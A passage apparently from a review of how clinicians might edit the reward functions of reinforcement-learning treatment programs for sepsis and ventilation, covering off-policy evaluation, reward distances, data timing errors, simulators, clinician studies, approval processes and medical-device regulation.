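Errors in the formula can also pass both tests. As printed, the duration term gives points during the first 48 hours of ventilation and nothing afterwards, although the text describes a penalty after 48 hours. This is probably a misprint, but if the program had used the printed version, the evaluation would have used it too.

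### What the limits offer an editor

Software for editing rewards could use the same approach to show how far a clinician can move a weight before the records stop being informative. Suppose the penalty for putting the tube back in is 0.2, and raising it to 0.3 leaves an effective sample of 200 patients, while raising it to 0.5 leaves 12. The larger penalty may be right, but the clinician could hardly tell from these records. The clinician could choose the smaller change, look for records from hospitals that treat such patients differently, or save the larger change for a prospective study.

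The consistency condition is biased towards current practice. In the earlier example, it would reject a policy worth 20 points because the doctors' treatment is worth 10, even if the improvement were real. Prasad and colleagues intended this bias. They argue that when a policy differs sharply from practice, the designer is more likely to have forgotten a constraint than to have discovered better treatment.

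That is a reasonable default, but it works against edits meant to correct common practice. The IntelliLung reward deliberately sets a lower oxygen range than doctors usually achieve, and a strict limit could rule it out. Variation between doctors helps with evaluation because, if some already aim for lower oxygen, the records include patients treated much as the new policy would treat them, even when the average doctor aims higher.

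The consistency limit also has no fixed clinical meaning. It compares values as a ratio, so all of them must be positive, and Prasad and colleagues added a constant in one test task to make them so. If the constant adds 100 points to both returns, values of 10 and 20 become 110 and 120. Their ratio falls from 2 to about 1.09, so a policy that failed the limit of 1.8 now passes.

### Comparing rewards without computing a policy

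Replanning after every small edit takes time, and the result depends on how well the training went. A *reward distance* compares two reward formulas directly, without replanning. Simply subtracting one formula's scores from the other's would be misleading, because doubling every score or adding potential shaping changes the scores but not the best policy.

EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), first removes any shaping:

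C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM̄

Here M(s) is the average reward for leaving state *s* with a randomly chosen treatment and next state, and M̄ is the average of M over all states. Two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same adjusted reward C. The program then calculates the correlation *c* between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − c)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. A reward that seems to favour a patient's collapse would have an EPIC distance of 0 from a sensible one if they differed only by shaping.

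STARC, a later family of distances from Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), can also account for how patients respond to treatment. It removes differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, scales both rewards to the same size and measures the remaining difference between them. A small STARC distance limits how much return a program could lose by maximising one reward instead of the other, and a large distance means some policies would lose a lot.

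The measured distance depends on which states are in the sample. Suppose two rewards both score low blood pressure at −1 and normal pressure at +1. One also gives +1 to very high pressure, and a clinician has edited the other to give −1. Both score only the patient's resulting state, so removing the shaping just shifts all the scores by a constant:

| Sample | Low | Normal | Very high | Correlation | EPIC distance |
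|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical records | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In typical records the edited and unedited rewards look almost the same, because doctors rarely let blood pressure get high enough for the edit to matter. But a policy trained on the unedited reward might often raise it that high, and then the difference would matter a great deal. If a team samples every state equally, much of the distance between the rewards may come from impossible patients, such as one whose mean pressure is higher than the systolic. The team could instead sample states from the old policy, the new policy and the doctors' treatment, and report all three distances.

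Measuring the distance between a black-box reward before and after retraining can also show whether it changed more than the clinicians intended, but not which version is better. Like *medR*'s selection measures, this distance assesses a reward without a policy, so the result is only as reliable as the standard of comparison.

### A timing error hidden by the test data

A policy can also be wrong because of how researchers prepared the data, even if its reward is perfect. Shengpu Tang and colleagues described one such error in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. Emory University, where Tang works, also published an account of the findings.

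Sepsis studies usually divide a patient's record into blocks of equal length. For a block from 8 am to noon, the program summarises the patient's measurements and pairs them with the treatment given in the same block, so the summary can include measurements taken after the treatment began. If a doctor started a vasopressor at 9 am because the patient's blood pressure was 50, and it then rose to 75, the average for the block might be about 70. The program would learn that the doctor gave a vasopressor in response to a pressure of about 70, so it would mistake an effect of the treatment for the reason behind it.

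Tang's team found this misalignment in 80% of the sepsis papers they examined, including their own earlier work. According to Emory, they showed that the flawed systems would recommend too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. The correction pairs the treatment given from 8 am to noon with the patient's condition up to 8 am. In simulations, policies trained on misaligned data did not change mortality, while correcting the timing lowered it by 8–10%. This simulated decrease doesn't predict how many lives the correction would save in a hospital.

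Evaluation missed the error because the test records had the same misalignment. The policy received information from the future in testing as well as in training, and scored well. Neither a better reward nor a larger effective sample would have exposed the error. Clinicians who noticed the strange recommendations might have blamed the reward and edited it to compensate, which would have added a second error.

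Real clinical decisions come at irregular times. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a 2026 simulated trial, found that forcing them into a fixed schedule can produce a policy that performs poorly when the timing varies. Standard evaluation could not detect this weakness when the test data followed the same schedule.

Shorter time steps may help. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) got the best and most stable results overall with one- and two-hour steps rather than the usual four-hour steps. But shorter steps also mean more decisions per patient, which reduces the effective sample size in importance sampling. Before judging any edit, a team should check the original timestamps to confirm that every measurement in a state was available when the doctor made the decision.

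### Scoring a policy with several rewards

If nobody knows the right weights, a policy that does well under only one set of them is risky. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) tested for this risk using records of 1,118 Dutch intensive care admissions for Covid-19. Their programs chose the oxygen concentration and the PEEP, the pressure that a ventilator maintains in the lungs at the end of each breath.

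The reward combined short-term changes in gas exchange with a final score for survival, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital. The team used six weightings of the two parts, from 0.25 to 8, trained 69,120 models and derived two policies from each. One policy always chose the treatment with the highest estimated value, and the other could change each ventilator setting by only one level at a time.

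Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well in a first evaluation. The team then scored these policies with the five weightings that had not been used to train them, a method they call cross off-policy evaluation, and 9,635 (56%) passed.

This test is useful for checking an edit to a weight. If a clinician doubles the weight on survival, the software can check whether the new policy still does well when that weight is half or twice the chosen value. A policy that fails isn't necessarily faulty, because a patient who cares mainly about survival may want one that scores poorly when short-term measurements dominate the reward. All six rewards contain the same outcomes, so the test can't detect an outcome that they all omit. With 138,240 candidates and only about 335 admissions in the test set, some policies will pass by luck.

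The researchers then inspected some of the surviving policies. One model was in the top tenth on the scores and had only positive results, but it consistently gave low values to a PEEP of 10–14 combined with 80–100% oxygen. Roggeveen and colleagues say this bias could disqualify the model from clinical use, though most of its advice was reasonable. Doctors may have used the setting mainly for very sick patients, in which case it would look harmful in the records and changing the reward would be the wrong remedy.

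Researchers have calculated *delta-Q*, the model's estimated value for its own recommendation minus its estimated value for the doctor's choice. Doctors can use a large delta-Q to find cases worth reviewing. But it can't prove that the doctor was wrong, because both values come from the same model and reward.

Predicted clinical outcomes are easier for doctors to judge than a return. *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* (Lee, Mahendra and Aswani, 2025) predicted each patient's next state as a weighted average over similar recorded patients on similar ventilator settings, then reported the gain in blood oxygen and the share of time on aggressive settings. Both quantities were already in the reward, so they show the trade-off the reward makes but not what it leaves out. The patient states also include blood pressure and fluid balance,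 so the same simulations could show doctors whether a gain in oxygen comes with harm elsewhere.

### Simulators and their circularity

A simulator lets a team try any number of edits to the reward and watch what each new policy does over a whole course of treatment. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) builds one for sepsis from MIMIC-III records, with six measurements of the patient's condition and three continuously adjustable treatments. The simulator combines simplified equations from physiology with a neural network that learns where real patients depart from them. It can predict a patient's condition after any length of time, so it doesn't need to divide treatment into fixed blocks of time.

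The reward in MedGym combines a version of the organ-failure score with a penalty for vasopressors. The simulator tracks lactate separately as a measure of safety. This helps users catch some wrong goals, because a policy that improves the organ-failure score while lactate rises probably exploits a gap in the reward. Users can replace the reward and the safety measure without rebuilding the rest of the simulator.

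Policies are trained and tested on simulated patients from the same source, so testing can miss the simulator's errors. If sicker patients received more vasopressor and the simulator wrongly models the drug as the cause of their deaths, a policy that withholds it will do well in both training and testing. MedGym tests its shared policies on simulated patients held out from training, but those patients come from the same database and method, so they can contain the same error.

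MedGym also fits a separate model to each patient's record, which shows how the patient responded to one course of treatment. Predictions for very different doses therefore depend on the equations and on what the network happened to learn.

A second simulator, built with another method and another hospital's records, would be a better test, though it too could confuse severe illness with the effects of treatment. Zhao recommends checking a simulator's predictions on the patient courses the new policy would produce, because good average accuracy under the doctors' treatment may not carry over to them.

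Simulators can also test the evaluation methods themselves, since a simulator can run a policy and measure its true return. Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick used simulated episodes of care in *EpiCare* to test four common off-policy evaluation methods. A team could test its checks on edited rewards in the same way, by introducing a known error into a reward and seeing which checks detect it.

### Silent running and trials

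Zhao's evidence ladder has six steps. Researchers first show that the decision problem makes clinical sense and then that the records can support the comparison. They then estimate the policy's value, run stress tests, conduct a prospective study, and monitor the policy in use. Old records can inform only the first four steps.

The fifth rung usually begins with silent running, in which the program runs live but doctors don't see its advice. This stage is planned for the AI Clinician and IntelliLung. It can reveal problems that don't show up in a cleaned database, such as laboratory results that arrive two hours late. It also prevents the timing error in the sepsis studies, because a live program can't use measurements that don't exist yet.

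Silent running doesn't show whether patients would do better under the program, since they still receive their doctors' treatment. But when a doctor disagrees with the program, the doctor's explanation may reveal a factor missing from the reward, such as a brain injury that requires a higher blood pressure.

A randomised trial can measure deaths, dialysis and recovery directly, regardless of the value the reward gives them. It can therefore reveal a wrong goal even if every earlier estimate was favourable, provided the researchers measure the outcome that the reward neglects. Zhao adds that a trial tests both the policy and how doctors respond to its advice, which they may accept, change, delay or ignore.

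Testing most edits in a trial would take too many patients. A trial needs about 6,000 patients in each group to detect a rise in survival from 80% to 82%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the difference. If a clinician edits the reward after a trial, the results apply to the old policy. The team then has to decide whether the new policy's recommendations are similar enough for the results to apply to it too.

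The sixth rung, monitoring, includes tracking which treatments the program recommends, how often doctors override it, and how different groups of patients fare. Using the program also changes the records available for checking the next edit. If doctors come to follow its advice almost every time, new records will contain very little evidence about any alternative policy.

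## Whether clinicians find the errors, and who may approve a change

When monitoring reveals a problem, someone still has to trace it to a term in the reward and correct that term. The case for editable rewards depends on clinicians being able to notice a wrong term, propose a better one and foresee how the change will affect treatment. A doctor may be better at some of these than others. Most would see that a high score for a systolic pressure of 200 mmHg is wrong, but they might disagree about the pressure at which the score should start to fall, and few could predict which patients would get a lower dose after the change.

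There is little direct evidence on whether clinicians find the errors in a learned reward. The intensivist who reviewed Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's reward questioned some of its scores, and two physicians reshaped risk curves with GAM Changer. Nobody had planted errors in those models, so the studies can't show what share of errors doctors find or how often they change something that was right. The larger experiments tested how people reacted to recommendations or predictions and did not show them a reward.

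### Safe and unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether doctors recognise dangerous advice. In a simulation suite, 38 intensive care physicians each assessed six sepsis patients, with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the doctor chose fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour, saw advice from a supposed AI system, and chose again. The doctor then said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the advice. The researchers had written all the advice. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which recommended far too much or too little fluid, vasopressor or both.

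The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. Counting requests for a senior opinion as stops raises the first figure to 92%, assuming the senior doctor would have stopped the advice. Two junior doctors stopped an unsafe recommendation but accepted it after the nurse argued for it.

These errors were relatively easy to notice, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of extreme doses may have raised the stopping rate. A wrong term in a reward might shift doses only slightly, or only in one type of patient.

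Because doctors also refused 29% of the safe recommendations, a refusal is weak evidence of a fault. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe. At the rates in this study, doctors would refuse about 17 of those 20, but also about 284 of the 980 safe ones. If a team searched the refusals for errors in the reward, only about 6% of them would involve unsafe advice.

The AI screen also showed four explanations: how much higher the program valued its dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important measurements, and the three most influential training examples. The first comes closest to showing the reward, but it combines the reward with predictions about the patient, so a doctor who doubted it could not tell which of the two was wrong.

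*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports gaze data from 19 of the doctors. They looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, mostly at the recommendation itself, but did not return to the chart or monitor more often to work out what was wrong. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, though the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was real. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but these ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at each one. High ratings for an editing tool, like those in GAM Changer's user study, are therefore poor evidence that it helps people find errors.

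Other kinds of explanation may work better. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports that explanations of chest X-ray readings can help readers check the evidence if the explanations can be verified against the image. The closest equivalent for a reward curve might be to link each part of the curve to the patient records it is based on.

### How clinicians reacted to the AI Clinician's advice

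Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from the records of 18,143 patients and studied how 24 intensive care clinicians used its advice. Each clinician made decisions about four patients while thinking aloud:

- For the first patient, the clinician had no advice.
- For the second, the screen gave a recommendation in words.
- For the third, it added a chart of the measurements that best explained how the program had grouped the patient.
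- For the fourth, it showed five treatments ranked by estimated value, and how often doctors had given each one.

The team chose moments when the program's advice differed from what doctors had usually done. Compared with words alone, the chart of measurements raised ratings of the advice's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. However, the clinicians chose the same treatment as the program about 42% of the time whichever version they saw, compared with 33% when they saw no advice. Half of the 24 clinicians "negotiated" with the program, for example by accepting the fluids and postponing the vasopressor, and seven ignored its advice.

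The clinicians found plenty to criticise, but editing the reward would have fixed few of their complaints:

| Complaint | Likely source | Would editing the reward help? |
|---|---|---|
| The program recommends 75 mL of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her" | The list of possible doses | No |
| The program has no ultrasound results and cannot see how ill the patient looks | Missing information | No |
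| Four hours is too long to commit to a risky treatment | The length of the time step | No |
| The program recommends a vasopressor before fluids | The reward, the model of how patients respond, or advice that is right but unfamiliar | Only if the reward is the cause |

One clinician expected a recommendation to depend on central venous pressure and was puzzled that the chart listed urea nitrogen instead. The reward scored only survival and included neither measurement. A clinician who responded by adding a venous pressure term to the reward would have changed the agent's goal to fix a problem with interpreting its recommendation.

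This study shows that experienced clinicians react to strange advice. It can't show whether they would recognise a faulty reward, because the charts described how the program had grouped patients and valued treatments but left out its goal.

### Why a visible mistake can go uncorrected

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) gives the strongest warning against relying on readers to find errors. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight variables, but the test apartments were chosen so that both versions almost always gave the same rounded price.

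The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-variable formula were best at predicting the model's output. But people who saw either formula corrected the inflated price less than people who saw no formula. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same result.

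Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out unusual apartments.

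An additive reward can contain a similar error. A bathroom adds value to most apartments, so the number for bathrooms looks sensible by itself, but the model leaves out how that value depends on the number of bedrooms. Doctors who read an additive reward one curve at a time could approve every curve and still miss that two features should have been combined.

However, the participants were not experts, and their task was to estimate prices, not to audit the formula. Doctors who review a reward without time pressure may do better. The results still suggest two easy precautions. Clinicians could sketch the curve they expect before they see the learned one, and the software could flag patients with unusual combinations of measurements.

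### Proposing a correction and foreseeing its effect

Sepsis treatment rarely provides a standard for judging whether the corrections clinicians propose are good. In the simulation suite, doctors with the same information about a patient prescribed very different doses. Among the 19 doctors with eye-tracking data, the average distance from the group's mean fluid dose was 217 mL an hour. The GAM Changer physicians had good reasons for their edits, but nobody compared those edits with the choices of other physicians.

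Predicting the effect of an edit is harder still. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people how a model's output would change if its input changed slightly. Participants were less accurate when the output took more operations to compute. A small additive reward needs few operations, so a clinician can probably predict how an edit will change a patient's score. Predicting how it will change treatment takes much more work, because with 25 possible treatments, two decisions in a row give 625 sequences, and each can lead to several patient states.

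It makes little sense to expect clinicians to work out which recommendations a change to the reward function would alter when a computer can replan and list them. But someone then has to decide whether the new recommendations are safe, and doctors in the simulation study sometimes missed even extreme doses.

### When competent clinicians disagree

Two clinicians can understand a reward equally well and want opposite changes. In the earlier example of 100 sepsis patients, a new policy saves one more life than current treatment but puts ten more patients on dialysis. With +100 for survival and −100 for death, the two score the same if the penalty for each patient on dialysis is 20 points. A clinician who sets this penalty at 10 will prefer the new policy, and one who sets it at 30 will prefer current treatment. A patient who dreads dialysis might want a penalty of 60.

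There are several ways to proceed:

| Method | What happens to the disagreement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | The program uses the mean of the proposed scores | One extreme proposal can decide the result |
| Panel consensus | Clinicians discuss the term until they agree | Senior members may dominate, and nobody may question a habit they all share |
| Local versions | Each hospital or unit uses its own reward | Each version has fewer records to test it |
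| Patient-specific weights | The program uses the patient's own priorities | An unconscious patient can't state any |

Averaging is quick but treats disagreement as measurement error. The mean of 10 and 30 is 20, so the program would score the two treatments equally and a tiny further edit would decide between them. If three clinicians propose 10, 10 and 60, the mean is about 27 and the program keeps current treatment, although two of the three prefer the new policy. Opposite edits can also cancel out, leaving the curve unchanged and later readers unaware that anyone disputed it. PiPrO's combined score is also a weighted average.

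A panel can find out why its members disagree. For example, one clinician may want to penalise a mean arterial pressure above 85 mmHg because high doses of vasopressor strain the heart, while another may object because some patients with a brain injury need that pressure. They have different patients in mind, so adding a term for brain injury to the reward would help more than compromising on the pressure limit.

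Local versions make sense where hospitals differ in equipment or patients. Zhao notes that a policy validated in one hospital may fail in another with different documentation or staffing, so each hospital would have to validate even a shared reward. But if 20 hospitals each edit their own copy, an error found in one may remain in the other 19, and each may have too few patients to detect a rare harm.

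Patients should have a say in trade-offs between outcomes they will have to live with, such as a slightly better chance of survival against months of dialysis. But whether a large volume of fluid damages the kidneys is a question of fact, and a clinician who is wrong about it needs evidence, whatever the patient prefers. A sensible arrangement would have a panel judge the medical facts and would weight outcomes by each patient's preferences, with a default weight for patients who can't express them.

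### Habits, shortages and old guidelines

An edit can make a clinician's personal habit part of the program's goal. Five participants in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues judged the program's advice by what they would have done themselves. Some also thought that other doctors gave too much fluid. If one of them added a penalty for fluid, the number in the formula would not show whether the penalty corrected a common mistake in the records or imposed one doctor's style on every patient in the hospital.

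Guidelines raise a similar problem because they can change. Eight participants expected the program to give fluids first and vasopressors second, the standard sequence. "We never jump straight to vasopressors," one said. But Sivaraman and colleagues cite some evidence that early vasopressors could help, and *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes a shift in practice away from fluids. Suppose a clinician adds 5 points for giving the usual minimum of 30 mL of fluid per kilogram, or 2.4 litres for an 80 kg patient. If a later guideline lowers that minimum, the program will still earn points for giving the old amount until somebody removes the term.

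Errors caused by temporary shortages are the easiest to prevent. A hospital with only two working dialysis machines might raise the penalty for kidney failure so that the program avoids treatments likely to lead to dialysis. The higher penalty could then remain after the hospital buys more machines. It would be better to leave the penalty unchanged and record the shortage as a separate limit with an expiry date.

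### Approving, recording and reversing an edit

*Artificial intelligence in health care* describes two traditional conditions for holding someone morally accountable for a decision: control over it, and enough understanding of its likely consequences. A clinician who edits a reward gains some control over the program's goal but may not understand how the edit will affect treatment. This is a good reason not to let the same person propose and approve a change. The paper also argues that developers and safety engineers should share accountability for harm.

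Hospitals in England already have a process that could accommodate such edits. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require a *safety case* for health IT systems, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Jia, Lawton and colleagues wrote one for a modified sepsis program in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2021), focusing on sudden changes in vasopressor dose. In their workflow, the doctor chooses a dose before seeing the program's advice, so the team can measure how the advice affects the doctor. Editing the reward leads to a new policy, so evidence about the old policy may no longer support the safety case.

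For edits to a reward, the process could have five steps:

1. Any clinician may propose an edit, but has to give a reason, the evidence for it, and a prediction of which patients will receive different treatment.
2. An engineer checks that the problem really comes from the reward, then replans and lists every type of patient whose recommended treatment changes.
3. Reviewers who did not propose the edit examine that list. They include a clinician from another unit and a safety engineer, and also patients if the edit changes a trade-off between outcomes.
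4. The new policy runs silently alongside the old one.
5. A named person approves the release and sets a date to review the edit again.

The predictions from the first step would gradually show how well clinicians foresee the effects of their edits.

Besides what GAM Changer saves about each edit, a record of a reward edit needs the old and new policies, the model of how patients respond, the data, the discount factor and the training settings, because any of these can change the recommended doses. Zhao would also record who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules must never be broken.

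The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much testing it needs. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, raising the penalty for a high vasopressor dose from 0.25 to 0.35 changed the dose for 500 of them, while raising it from 0.35 to 0.45 would change the dose for none. A hospital could require full revalidation when more than a set share of recommendations changes, when any change involves a known hazard, or when the new treatment is rare in the records. Events outside the software, such as a new guideline or a change in the patients the hospital admits, should also trigger a review. If the data or outcomes drift materially after release, Zhao recommends review, a return to the earlier version, or a new prospective evaluation.

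Restoring the old formula doesn't necessarily restore the old treatment. Retraining the policy may produce a slightly different one by chance, so the hospital should save each approved policy and reload it. Undoing an edit can also cause problems if later edits depend on it. Suppose one edit removes the penalty for high creatinine and a second raises the penalty for high urea to compensate. Undoing only the first would penalise poor kidney function twice, in a combination nobody has tested.

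Switching policies also requires care when patients are in the middle of treatment. If the new policy recommends a much lower vasopressor dose than the old one, an immediate switch could cause the kind of sudden drop that Jia and colleagues tried to prevent. The doctor would have to manage the transition by hand.

### Whether regulators would treat an edit as a significant change

In the United States, the first question is whether the program is a medical device. Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026) summarises the four criteria that exempt some decision-support software from device regulation, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A readable reward might help them do this, but the recommendations also depend on predictions that the reward doesn't show.

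The exemption probably doesn't cover a program that recommends one specific dose. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), software that gives a specific treatment directive fails another of the criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intends not to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate, but sepsis usually has several. A program that offers several reasonable treatments has a better chance of exemption, and edits to its reward might then need no FDA review.

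Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a device manufacturer can describe future changes in advance and ask the FDA to authorise them along with the device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact.

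A plan for an editable reward might allow the penalty for a high vasopressor dose to vary between 0.2 and 0.4, list the tests each new value must pass, and rule out release if hazardous recommendations increase. It could hardly cover a tool that lets clinicians redraw any curve, because the manufacturer couldn't describe those changes beforehand. The plan also belongs to the manufacturer, so a hospital that edited the reward outside the plan's limits could not rely on it.

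Without a plan, the usual American test for a cleared device is whether a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. European law has comparable tests. For devices in the highest risk class, the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, to approve changes that could affect safety or performance. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, would require a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. A hospital that made such a modification would take on the provider's legal duties.

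These tests are based on a change's effects and don't mention reward formulas. An edit that changes the recommended doses for many seriously ill patients would very probably count as significant, and one that changes no recommendations probably would not. Cases in between are unclear. If an edit affects 2% of patients, the answer may depend on which patients they are and how much their doses change. A series of small edits is harder to classify, because ten edits that each change 2% of recommendations could together change up to 20%.

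The rules may become clearer. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators has published guidance meant to harmonise these plans between countries. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the FDA has also made AI a guidance priority for the 2027 fiscal year. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency's August 2026 discussion paper on such devices sets no policy. A treatment program with a learned reward also need not use generative AI.
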